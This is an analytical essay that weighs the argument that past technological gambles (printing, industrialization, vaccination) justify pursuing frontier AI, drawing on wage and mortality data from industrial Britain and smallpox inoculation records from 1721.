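# Risky innovations of earlier generations, what their descendants inherited, and the comparison with frontier AI

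## The argument from past gambles

The argument from past gambles starts from technologies such as fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. These upset the societies that adopted them, and some did great harm, yet few people alive today would wish them away. Proponents conclude that the present generation may take a comparable risk with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, investors and bloggers have put forward versions of the argument since 2023, often in reply to people who want to slow or stop AI development.

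A *technological gamble* is the adoption of a technology whose possible harms are large and uncertain at the time, even if no one decided on the adoption as a whole. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the effort to build more capable ones. Some of its builders call it dangerous because they expect far more capable systems and cannot be sure those systems will act as people intend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls himself an optimist in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) but warns that "success isn't certain".

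### The four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier generations took large technological risks without asking their descendants.
2. Those descendants are better off as a result, and they approve.
3. It can therefore be right for one generation to impose such risks on later ones.
4. Frontier AI is a gamble of the same kind.

The conclusion is that the present generation may go ahead with frontier AI. Writers who argue this way tend to state the history and the conclusion but not the moral step between them, so it helps to go through the terms one at a time.

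*Descendants* are people born after a technology has taken hold, who inherit its benefits and harms. The *transition generation* is the people who are alive while the technology spreads and live through the disruption. The standard historical example of a transition generation is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* points out that people after industrialization were more numerous and richer than ever before, and that the Luddites' name has become an insult. The people who use it as an insult are descendants, who never had to compete with the new machines.

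*Endorsement* is descendants' considered approval, after the outcome, of what an earlier generation did. A woman whose parents emigrated before her birth endorses the move if she knows what they sacrificed and is still glad they went. Enjoying her life in the new country would not be enough on its own. Step 2 therefore contains two claims, that descendants are better off and that they approve on reflection, and evidence of higher incomes supports only the first.

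The move from approval to permission in step 3 depends on when we judge the choice. To judge a choice *ex ante* is to judge it by what people could know before the outcome, and to judge it *ex post* is to judge it by how things turned out. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has done no harm ex post, but he was still reckless ex ante. Descendants can only approve ex post, while a generation deciding whether to take a risk can only judge it ex ante.

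Even if some past gambles were right, that shows only that a gamble can be right. AI would have to share whatever made them right, and it is not obvious what that was. It could have been good odds, the consent of the people exposed, or a lack of alternatives. But if they were right simply because they paid off, AI does not have that feature yet.

The remaining claim, step 4, is that AI belongs with the earlier cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend something close to it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they group AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, however large its effects. They argue against the view of AI as a separate species or potential superintelligence, and their aim is not to justify a gamble, but anyone who accepts their grouping accepts most of step 4.

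People who reject grouping frontier AI with past gambles usually do so because of the size of the worst outcome. A *recoverable loss* is a harm after which people survive, learn and can change course. A kitchen fire is recoverable for a family that gets out, repairs the kitchen and buys an extinguisher. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Even a fire that kills everyone in the house falls short of this, because the neighbours can still learn from it. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), describes many experts' fear that a superintelligence whose aims do not match human values could cause a catastrophe and possibly extinction.

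The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the wording that Skeptic magazine quotes, defines existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is a broader category than humanity. If AI systems replaced people and went on to flourish, a definition based on human extinction would count that as a catastrophe, but Bostrom's wording might leave room to deny that it was one.

### Cowen's plunge

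The economist Tyler Cowen made a much-discussed version of the argument in a March 2023 blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Cowen 2023). He argues that Americans have lived for a lifetime in a bubble "outside of history", sustained by American dominance, which brought relative physical safety, and by the absence of truly radical technological change. He writes that AI is now bringing such change, and that American dominance may be ending too. He expects many people to panic and fortunes to rise and fall, but he also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, at least as far as the technology is concerned.

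Cowen's main historical case is the printing press. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but he says it also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler, Mao's Red Book, the Wars of Religion and the bloody seventeenth century. He thinks it moot whether one can blame the press for these, and says anyone redoing world history would still take it "in a heartbeat". He makes a related point about fossil fuels and fire. Nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea of what it would change, and somebody could have made an excellent case against fire by arguing that everything would burn.

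Cowen uses these cases to argue for "radical agnosticism". He holds that nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term results of a radical technology, so every specific scenario is unlikely, and extinction through AI is one distant possibility among many. He thinks people who argue about the subject grow gloomier because destroying is easier than creating, which makes stories of destruction easier to tell, while the ways a changed society might hold together are hard to picture in advance. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty gives no reason to expect safety. Cowen's post is also inconsistent, because if nobody can predict where radical technologies lead, then nobody can predict that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. The only basis he offers for his optimism is the record of earlier technologies, and using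 that record to expect a good outcome is a forecast.

He moves from agnosticism to action by arguing that staying put is not an option. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that the calm period is ending anyway, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". For him, the question is then whether people get anything in return for the upheaval. With AI they might get widely available intelligence and help against other existential risks, and the United States might keep its dominance a little longer. If Americans wait, he expects a "more Chinese" version of the problem of controlling AI, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", and immediately adds that we already have.

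Cowen has kept to this premise. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, an online magazine, he argued that slowing AI is tempting but that America's enemies will not slow down. In a later column that year, he recounts that a friend asked in a group chat what could stop or significantly slow AI, and that he answered "Not much".

Cowen's premise that the world cannot stand still changes the *baseline* for judging AI, meaning what would have happened without the technology, or with a later or safer version of it. A household's new boiler may look good compared with a cold house, but less good compared with a better boiler it could have bought. Cowen compares AI with a turbulent world without it instead of a calm one, and he is right that this makes AI look better. But his premise rules out only the calm world. It leaves largely open whether a slower or more careful route to the same technology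 would be better.

*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, a friendly critique on the blog For Our Posterity, accepts that the plunge into AI is happening. It disagrees with Cowen that the main question is whether to choose the plunge or stasis, because the useful work lies in solving the technical problem of controlling AI as it develops. It also objects that the people who correctly predicted recent AI progress are largely the people who worry about control, including the heads of the AI laboratories. By September 2026 the industry's leading figures were calling for slower innovation, according to The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026), which judged that slowing down would be right but hard, both practically and politically.

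Cowen supports precautions such as constructive work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he has funded some of this work through Emergent Ventures. His real argument against the slower route concerns China, and it depends on whether rivals would slow down as well. In 2023 he supported it by citing the weakness of the World Trade Organization and the United Nations and the failure to stop the war in Ukraine. That judgement about diplomacy could have been correct in 2023 and still go out of date, unlike the lesson he takes from the printing press.

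### Three readings

Suppose a grandfather once staked the family farm on an untried crop and made the family rich. His grandson now wants to stake the farm on another untried crop, and his sister objects. He can tell her that the last gamble paid off, so this one probably will too. He can argue that their grandfather had the right to take such a risk, so he has it as well. Or he can say that she has lived on the proceeds all her life and is in no position to complain. People who appeal to past technologies make all three arguments, often in the same paragraph, and each needs a different kind of reply.

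The first argument is a forecast that AI will probably turn out well because past technologies did. Rikki Schlott's 2026 commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nearly states it in its title, which begins *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* and goes on to remind readers that technology "Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, adds a record of false alarms, arguing that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. He grants that many of the same technologies also led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to fear. He invests in technology companies and gains if readers agree with him, which is a reason to check his history but does not refute it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the simplest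 version of the argument, which is that humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate of human extinction is zero, and any estimate of the threat from technology ought to start there. The essay concedes that we can learn only so much from the past. A forecast of this sort can fail because the earlier cases went worse than people remember, because AI does not belong among them, or because having survived so far is weak evidence that we will continue to survive.

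The second is a *moral precedent*. Earlier people were allowed to take their risks, so we are allowed to take ours. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another essay from the same forum, ends with the writer happy to trade the known world for material progress, "just as I am glad my ancestors took it in theirs". This argument could hold even if the odds were poor, since a right to take a chance does not depend on winning. It could also fail when the odds are excellent. If the ancestors wronged the people on whom they imposed the risk, their example shows that a wrong can have welcome results, but it does not give their descendants permission to do the same. Andreessen goes further and calls the development of AI a moral obligation to our children. A precedent cannot establish this, because the fact that people were once free to do something does not show that others must do it now.

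The third is a *demand for consistency*, which holds that anyone who would not undo industrialization cannot object to AI now. The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of this argument in *This time is always different*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that most people who predict doom from a new technology welcomed some earlier upheaval, and that they justify their new wariness by describing scenarios of huge loss. Because almost every big change was unprecedented in some respect, he wants concrete reasons to expect this one to be unusually bad compared with the record, beyond the fact that some feature of AI is unprecedented. He also expects blocking AI to go badly, since regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly as a result.

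The demand for consistency is fair, but it has no force against anyone who never approved of the earlier gambles. The objector can meet it by naming a difference that matters, such as the size of the worst outcome. She can also say that an earlier gamble was reckless given what people knew at the time and still be glad it succeeded, as a drunk driver's passenger might be glad to have arrived safely. Whether she would undo industrialization is a separate question from whether it was right to begin it. Undoing it today would take food, medicine and heating from billions of people who depend on it, so she can consistently oppose that and still think the mill owners and legislators of 1800 acted wrongly.

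### Five questions for each case

Every reading of the argument depends on what happened in the historical cases, and answering five questions would supply most of what the argument needs.

- What did people know at the time?
- Who decided?
- Who paid?
- Who gained?
- Could people undo it?

How a choice looked when it was made depends on what people knew then. Asking who decided shows whether anyone made a choice that could serve as a precedent, and whether those who chose also bore the risk. Those who bore the losses and those who gained may be the same people or may have lived a century apart, and averaging across all of them would hide the difference. The last question distinguishes losses that could be recovered from losses that could not.

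The answers can differ within a single case, such as the printing press. According to Cowen, people knew almost nothing about what it would bring. If the press contributed to the religious wars, Europeans of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries bore the losses, while later readers got most of the gains. Nobody could have recalled the press once it had spread, but the losses were recoverable in the sense that matters here, since the survivors and their children could still write, argue and change their institutions. A society can therefore recover from the harm done by a technology it cannot withdraw, and an answer about whether a gamble can be undone should cover both the technology and the harm.

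The Collingridge dilemma connects two of the questions. In the version that the science fiction writer David Brin (2025) quotes in *The Seldon Paradox*, a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and later the system locks in and becomes difficult to change. People therefore have the most power to change a technology when they know least about its effects. Brin adds that when technologies expand human vision, memory and attention, their positive effects usually take a generation or more to start overcoming the quicker negative ones. If he is right, the generation that lives through the transition will regularly see more harm than benefit, even when the technology is a good one.

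Cowen expects a transition of this kind for AI. In a talk that Fortune (2026) reported, he predicted that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. According to the article, the harder problem is psychological, social and institutional adjustment. He thinks the people most at risk are Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners, who spent decades acquiring elite credentials. They are better connected than the textile workers who lost out in the 1810s, but the question of who bears the losses applies equally to them.

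### Did anybody gamble?

A gambler, in the ordinary sense, knows that he is betting, has some idea of the stakes and can walk away. Hardly any of this fits the printing press. In *We are an information revolution species* (2023), Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, describes an information revolution twenty generations long, in which paper, woodblocks, movable type, pamphlet networks, telegraphy, radio and television arrived in succession, and none of these changes came all at once. Thousands of people decided whether to buy a press, print a pamphlet or learn to read, but no one decided whether Europe should have print.

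Cowen writes that we "designed/tolerated our decentralized society" so that we could take the plunge, but designing a society to take a risk is very different from tolerating the risk, and only designing it comes close to placing a bet. Hanson notes that societies have blocked changes that outside forces later unblocked, but he knows of no committee with the power to hold a change back until it seemed good and then let it through. He offers this as a reason to distrust a pause on AI. It is also a reason to doubt that "our ancestors" ever made the decision that the argument attributes to them.

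The argument from past gambles can be read as a forecast or as a moral precedent, and only the precedent requires that someone chose the gamble, because permission applies to acts. If societies that drifted into powerful technologies mostly did well, that is evidence about what such technologies do, whether or not anyone was in charge. The history of printing, however, consists of many small acts, each by a person who risked a little and could foresee a little. Every one of those acts may have been permissible, but it does not follow that a single actor could have permissibly chosen their combined consequences, including wars, on everybody's behalf.

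Frontier AI looks more like a bet in the ordinary sense. Clark writes that the leading laboratories are "putting our money down" on a prediction that AI systems will get "much, much better", with tens of billions of dollars going into AI training infrastructure in 2025 and hundreds of billions expected the year after. The bettors are few, they know they are betting, and some have publicly described the possible loss. Cowen and Hanson can fairly reply that competition between companies and countries leaves each bettor less free to stop than this suggests. But the more deliberate the choice about AI is, the less the example of early modern Europe's printers can justify it, since they never faced a choice of that size.

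## Industrialization: early losses and later gains

Most versions of the argument from past gambles rely on the Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand tools and muscle to coal, steam and machinery that began in Britain around 1760. By 1870 Britain had railways, mechanized mills and a largely urban population, and other countries were catching up. Global life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since 1900, and almost nobody disputes that industry made later generations far richer. Historians disagree about how the people who lived through the change fared, a dispute known as the standard-of-living debate. Optimists hold that ordinary workers gained early, while pessimists hold that they gained little, or lost, until about the mid-nineteenth century.

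### What people knew and who decided

Nobody in 1760 could have foreseen the Britain of 1870, and even leading economists who later studied industrialization did not expect workers to benefit from it. David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus believed that any rise in income would make the population grow until wages fell back to subsistence, and Karl Marx believed that labour-saving machines would hold wages down. The economic historian Robert Allen finds in *Engels' pause* (2009) that these forecasts fit the first half of the nineteenth century quite well but fail for the second half. The best theories of the time therefore gave no reason to expect that hardship in the mills would lead to prosperity for the workers' great-grandchildren.

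People measured the harm long before they did much about it. The state began registering deaths in England and Wales in 1837, and within a few years officials could compare death rates between towns. A review from the 1840s of the *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners* on large towns reports that about one person in 30 died each year in Manchester and one in 29 in Liverpool, compared with one in 46 in England as a whole.

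As with printing, no one decided on industrialization as a whole. Inventors, mill owners and landlords made separate decisions, and Parliament set many of the terms. It made machine-breaking a capital offence in 1812 and taxed imported grain under the Corn Laws until 1846, which kept bread expensive. Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only about one man in five could vote, and few of those voters worked in mills. So most of the people who shaped industrialization did not live in the neighbourhoods it created.

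### Wages and output

In the best-known optimistic estimate, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850 after a long stagnation. *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016), a set of teaching notes from UMass Dartmouth, describes this as a bigger rise than earlier optimists had found.

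In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein re-estimated what manual workers earned and what they paid for goods, and adjusted the result for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the extra costs of town life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, or at most 0.2% a year.

Allen compared Feinstein's wage estimates with estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. The difference went to the owners of capital. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845,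 shortly before it began to ease. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

The economic historian Gregory Clark disagrees. He believes that wages grew faster than Feinstein thought and output grew more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. The dispute depends on how prices and property income are measured. Allen's *Pessimism preserved* (2007) compares the two men's price indices, accepts some of Clark's improvements, rejects others, and produces an index much closer to Feinstein's. On output, Allen objects that Clark used rents on new lettings, which rise ahead of average rents when prices are rising, and so overstated the national income of 1801. He also reports that Clark's own wage index shows a pause, though a shorter and shallower one. Allen is a party to this dispute, but his last point damages Clark's case because it means that the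 choice of index affects how bad the pause was more than whether it happened.

Newer work has moved the debate from wage rates to working time. Most wage series multiply a day's pay by an assumed number of working days. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2019) instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that the older method understates labour incomes during the Industrial Revolution. This only partly supports the optimists, because an earlier version of the paper explains that the older estimates assumed too short a working year, so part of the extra income was payment for extra work. Women who could not work long hours lost ground both to men and to women who could work full-time, according to Humphries and Weisdorf's *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*.

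The dispute over wages has resurfaced in arguments about AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by ITIF, a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, calls the story of stagnant wages "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". The story is certainly contested, but it would be simply wrong only if Feinstein and Allen had both made large errors in the same direction, which nobody has shown.

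### Why wages lagged

The argument from past gambles depends a good deal on whether the early losses were necessary for the later gains or resulted from bad luck and bad policy. If they were avoidable, the industrialization that happened should be compared with a better-managed one, which could have given descendants the same gains without the suffering.

Allen thinks the lag was built into the growth itself. In his model, better technology makes each worker more productive, but only if there are machines, workshops and houses to go with the work. He estimates that capital and labour could hardly stand in for each other in 1810. Faster technical progress after 1800 therefore made capital scarce, which pushed profits up and left wages flat. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for new capital had to come out of profits and rents. He fits the link with a simple equation:

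investment ÷ national income = 0.138 × rent's share + 0.196 × profit's share

With rent and profit each at 20% of income, as in the late eighteenth century, this gives an investment rate of about 7%. With profit at 40% and rent at 10%, as in the mid-nineteenth century, it gives about 9%. The measured rate rose from about 6% in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Eventually capital caught up with the new technology, and wages then rose with output.

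He also ran the model under other conditions. Without faster technical progress, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. Without population growth, there was hardly any pause, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many extra workers. The model correctly reproduced when wages began to rise, although he had not built in that timing. But he fixed the income shares for 1770 and 1860 in advance, so the model is better evidence about when inequality rose than about how much.

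The rival explanation for the pause is bad luck and bad policy. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws then kept them high. Allen's model reproduces the pause without these factors, and he suspects they were incidental, but that does not show they had no effect. His claim that wages could not have kept pace with productivity also assumes that only private property owners could fund investment. Parliament could have funded it by taxing profits to build drains and houses, though the Parliament of 1820 was very unlikely to consider this.

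### Health in the towns

Wages do not measure the harm from disease, smoke or child labour. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* acknowledges that average income could have risen modestly while working-class living standards fell, once unemployment, pollution, crowding and child labour are counted.

Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney made the strongest case for a health crisis. They estimated that life expectancy at birth in towns of over 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed local politics. In his account, small employers and workers stopped cooperating politically, and ratepayers refused to pay for water, housing and vaccination in rapidly growing towns.

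Romola Davenport's *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020) challenges Szreter and Mooney's account of a mortality crisis in the 1830s and 1840s. Their figures for the 1830s came only from Glasgow's burial records, and those for the 1840s only from Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport used the official returns to calculate life expectancy in seven large towns in 1838–44 and got an average of 33 years. Szreter and Mooney's figures for the same towns also average 33 in the 1850s and in the 1860s. These averages are dreadful, but they do not show a temporary crisis. For Manchester, Davenport gets 28 years where Szreter and Mooney have 25.3. Both figures can be right, because theirs covers only the urban sub-districts, with about 164,000 people, while hers covers the whole registration district of about 192,000, including some countryside.

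She does find that more children aged one to four died from the 1830s onwards, but the increase also appears in places with no mills. In the rural Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, 48 in every 1,000 one-year-olds died before the age of five in 1825–37, and in the surrounding districts 86 did in 1838–44. Child deaths also rose in Stockholm, which was barely growing. Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever, which seems to have become more deadly in the 1830s. It cannot explain the whole increase, since it caused only about 7% of deaths at those ages in her Manchester records for 1830–44. Szreter and Mooney have contested her conclusions, and Davenport's *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* (2021) is her reply.

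Industrial towns were not unusually deadly compared with earlier cities. London's life expectancy was perhaps 18 to 22 years in the early and middle eighteenth century. Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, finds that urban mortality fell between about 1750 and 1820. But a farm worker who moved to Manchester still moved to a more dangerous place. Even if no town got worse, the growth in the share of people living in towns would have tended to raise the national death rate. National life expectancy stopped improving after about 1820 and did not rise steadily again until the 1870s.

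Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon attribute roughly a third of the extra mortality in towns to industrial coal. They estimated local coal use in the 1850s from how many people worked in each industry and how much coal it burned per worker. Their result is compatible with Davenport's findings, because she mostly asks why deaths rose over time, while they ask why smoky places had higher mortality than clean ones.

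Adult height is a rough measure of childhood food and illness. Military records suggest that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born a little earlier, which also weakens the optimists' case. Critics reply that recruits were volunteers, so a good civilian job market would have left the army with poorer and shorter men. Humphries collected more than 600 working-class autobiographies and found that children started work younger as industrialization got under way. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, which suggests that employing them there had been common.

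### How the gains reached descendants

Knowledge was the easiest thing to inherit, because a child born in 1890 could use what engineers had learned about steam and steel without suffering through their mistakes. Capital was the next easiest, since railways, waterworks and machinery outlasted the workers who built them, and profits paid for more. Institutions took longer to develop, as people adapted to harms that had already happened. Many urban working men got the vote only in 1867, and Parliament passed its main Public Health Act in 1875, some thirty years after officials had counted the deaths in Manchester.

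Industrialization explains only part of the fall in mortality. Scarlet fever caused about 13% of deaths among English and Welsh children aged one to four in the 1870s, under 4% in the 1880s and 2% in the 1890s, apparently because the bacterium became less virulent. Davenport considers this a major reason why more young children began to survive. If the disease rose and declined independently of industry, industrialization caused neither the scarlet fever deaths of the 1840s nor the later recovery from them.

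Britain could not have undone industrialization by the middle of the nineteenth century, because its population had roughly doubled since 1801 and the old economy could not have fed and clothed so many people. The technology was there to stay, but society could and did recover from most of the harm, through drains, factory inspectors and trade unions. The loss was therefore recoverable in the sense used earlier, which applies to a society as a whole and not to individuals, such as a child who died of diarrhoea in a Manchester cellar.

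### A Manchester labourer and his great-grandchild

At 28 years to a generation, a labourer born in Manchester around 1810 would have a child born in about 1838, a grandchild in about 1866 and a great-grandchild in about 1894. Reliable death records begin after his birth, so the earliest mortality figures are those his children faced.

| | Labourer's time | Great-grandchild's time |
|---|---|---|
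| Real wage, 1800 = 100 (from Allen) | 100 in 1830, 129 in 1860 | 245 in 1900 |
| Output per worker, 1800 = 100 (from Allen) | 121 in 1830, 169 in 1860 | 254 in 1900 |
| Life expectancy at birth, Manchester (from Davenport) | 28 years (1838–44) | 36 years (1891–1900) |
| Chance of reaching age five, Manchester (from Davenport) | 56% | 65% |

The first two rows compound Allen's yearly growth rates. Those rates are national averages for all workers, so an unskilled man in Manchester may have done better or worse. In the third row, Davenport calculated the 28 years herself and took the 36 from Szreter and Mooney. The last row combines her death rates for infants and for young children.

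The labourer starts work at about ten and reaches fifty in 1860. His real wage does not change for the first ten years, but by the end of his working life it is 29% higher than when he started. If it had risen in step with output per worker since 1800, he would have earned about ten years' extra pay, at the 1800 rate, over those forty years. Whether he was owed that money depends on the argument about savings. In Allen's model, paying it to him would have left too little to invest, and he and his descendants would have grown richer more slowly.

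He may still have been better off than he would have been without industry, at least in money, because there is no growth in the same model when technical progress stays at its old pace. His losses are harder to value in money. He worked longer hours in worse air, and nearly half the children born in his town died before they were five.

His great-grandchild joins a workforce whose average wage is nearly twice what he earned at fifty. But life expectancy in Manchester had risen only to 36 by the 1890s, still below the 41 years that officials calculated for England as a whole in 1841. The figure of 36 assumes the death rates of the 1890s, which kept falling, so the child could expect to live longer than that. A boy, however, would have turned twenty in 1914, when the First World War began. The large gains went to people born later, after urban life expectancy had caught up with the countryside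 in the 1930s.

The losses and gains of industrialization fell on different people, sometimes a century apart. Nobody could compensate the labourers who bore the losses, and the children who died left no descendants to share in the gains.

### Who the balance leaves out

This comparison understates the losses because it follows one British family, and its figures for wages, profits and output cover only Great Britain. Manchester's mills got most of their raw cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. By 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved there. Unlike a spinner on stagnant wages, they could not leave for another employer, and their children were born into slavery. When Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the enslaved. Historians disagree about how far profits from slavery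 financed British industry. The answer affects what Britain owed, but the enslaved cotton workers' losses were the same either way.

Colonized economies are missing as well. In the 1760s, weavers in England and India used similar looms, as Allen notes. By the late nineteenth century, British and American weavers had power looms, while weavers in poorer countries still worked by hand. Indian spinners and weavers lost much of their market to Lancashire cloth, under a colonial government that did not want to protect them. A British average leaves out their losses, and later growth obscures them in a world average today.

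The countries that industrialized later benefited from other countries' experience. They could import vaccines, sewers and the germ theory of disease along with the machines. Their people still suffered during the transition, but they did not have to spend decades finding out why people in towns died. This suggests that a good part of Britain's early toll came from ignorance and neglect, and that the toll could have been smaller with the same technology. It is also the strongest evidence that adopting a technology later or more slowly can be worthwhile, although some of the knowledge existed only because Britain had gone first. Other costs, including those of the carbon dioxide from burning coal, came later.

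### Farming and the longer view

In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, accepts that technology has been good for people in the long run but argues that the largest transitions hurt most of the people living through them. His main examples are farming, which he says brought around ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, and industrialization, whose harmful phase he says lasted closer to a hundred years. He exempts vaccines, sanitation and infection control, and considers refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles likely exceptions too. He argues that these help their users directly, whereas technologies that change production or coordination tend to strengthen people who already have power.

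If he is right about farming, hundreds of generations born after it took hold would have inherited its costs, and they too are descendants by this report's definition. That is a bigger problem for the argument from past gambles than losses limited to the generation that made the transition. The claim that descendants approve of farming considers only the most recent ones.

The skeletons partly support him. In many regions early farmers were shorter than the foragers before them, with more tooth decay and more signs of infection and poor nutrition. But bones only show damage if the person lived long enough for the bone to react, so damaged skeletons can come from the hardier members of a population. Shorter lifespans are much harder to establish than worse teeth, since foragers also lost many of their children. Farming did not make people equally unhealthy everywhere. In the seventeenth and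 eighteenth centuries, by Davenport's account, infant deaths were below 100 per 1,000 births in the most remote English parishes, but between 209 and 270 in four small market towns. All of these people lived in a farming society, and crowding and contact with strangers seem to have caused many of the deaths.

Manheim's account of industry needs more correction. He writes that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. Fewer than half of all Britons had an occupation, so factories would have employed more than two thirds of all workers when machinery had transformed only a few industries. Inspectors in the late 1830s counted roughly 420,000 people in textile mills. Manheim may have meant the share of workers in all industry, including mines, building sites and cottage workshops. He is right that child mortality rose in the middle of the century, but it also rose in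 the countryside. The wage evidence does not show that the vast majority became poorer either, because on Feinstein's figures the average family was about as well off as before or slightly better off. His phrase "a century" is better supported. Wages stagnated for about forty years and life expectancy for about fifty, and on Allen's figures wages did not catch up with output until around 1900.

Manheim also asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and then whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people immediately affected. He admits that this was a leading question and that a neutral version had produced a list of benefits. A chatbot will usually find a plausible case when asked for one, so the added examples of writing, iron and electricity do little to support his argument. That leaves farming and industry as evidence, and he worries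 about drawing a rule from so few cases.

The main reply in the comments is that life before industry was also harsh. One commenter points out that deaths had exceeded births in cities since Roman times, and that children had always worked because their families were too poor to do without their labor. The history of mortality supports the first point for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when European cities depended on migrants to maintain their populations. Manheim answers that the harm in areas that industrialized early was still huge, and the evidence on coal smoke supports him. He also grants that regulation stopped the worst abuses.

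The harshness of life before industrialization is good evidence against the idea that industry destroyed a contented peasantry. It is much weaker evidence that the losses were worth it, because hardship in 1760 does not explain why Manchester's children still had to wait for clean water in 1860. The same commenter notes that Rome had aqueducts some fifteen hundred years earlier, and he finds it hard to believe that London needed to wait so long for better sewers.

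## Vaccination: small risks tested on a few people first

Vaccination exposes the body to a harmless or weakened form of a germ, or to part of one, so that the immune system can fight off the disease later. It has the cleanest record of the technologies that optimists cite, and even David Manheim, a critic of large technological transitions, makes an exception for it. Unlike the Manchester labourer, a vaccinated child takes a small risk and gets the protection herself, usually within weeks.

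Developing vaccination also posed little risk to later generations. At nearly every stage, someone tried the new method on a few people and watched the results before going further. The first stage, which used live smallpox, put the most bystanders at risk.

### Inoculation in Boston

Before vaccines there was inoculation, also called variolation. The operator put matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in a healthy person's skin. The patient usually had a milder case of smallpox and, after recovering, was immune for life. The practice was centuries old in China and common in the Ottoman Empire, according to *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, a commentary on an eighteenth-century account of inoculation. Some Europeans and colonists took it up in the 1720s, though few of their doctors trusted its long record elsewhere.

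Cotton Mather, a Boston minister, learned of inoculation from enslaved Africans and later read reports by doctors in Turkey, according to Mass Moments' *June 26, 1721*. When sailors brought smallpox to Boston in the spring of 1721, the surgeon Zabdiel Boylston was the only medical man who took Mather seriously. When and Where in Boston's *Smallpox Inoculations are first administered in Boston* lists Boylston's first patients as his six-year-old son, an enslaved man named Jack, and Jack's small son. Jack could not refuse, so this small trial did not rely on volunteers. The authorities ordered Boylston to stop because they thought inoculation spread the infection, but he continued, sometimes in secret, according to American Heritage's *When Cotton Mather Fought Smallpox*.

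Boylston kept count of his patients, and James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society, collected similar figures from all over England. The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* gives both men's numbers, and the death rates below follow from them.

| | Died | Survived | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, natural smallpox | 844 | 4,915 | 14.7% |
| Boston, inoculated | 6 | 276 | 2.1% |
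| England, natural smallpox | 2,848 | 19,303 | 12.9% |
| England, inoculated | 13 | 611 | 2.1% |

On these figures natural smallpox was about seven times as deadly as inoculation in Boston. But a Bostonian in 1721 was not choosing between the two. She was choosing between a mild case for certain and some chance of a severe one. Inoculation was the better bet for her only if

chance of catching smallpox × 14.7% > 2.1%

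which means a chance of more than about 14.5%. That year 5,759 of roughly 10,600 Bostonians caught smallpox naturally, or more than half. Among everyone who went without inoculation, about 8.2% died, nearly four times the rate among Boylston's patients. Someone who had never had smallpox faced worse odds than that, because the 8.2% also covers people whom an earlier epidemic had left immune. Someone who waited until the epidemic was fading faced better odds. With no smallpox in town, a 2% chance of death would have been a very poor bargain.

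The comparison is biased if healthier people chose inoculation, and critics at the time complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and the sick. But this could explain the whole gap only if Boylston's patients were about one-seventh as likely as other people to die of natural smallpox, and the English figures were much the same across many different operators. The Boston estimate also rests on only six deaths among the inoculated. The James Lind Library puts the true ratio there between 3.2 and 15, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, though even the low end favors inoculation.

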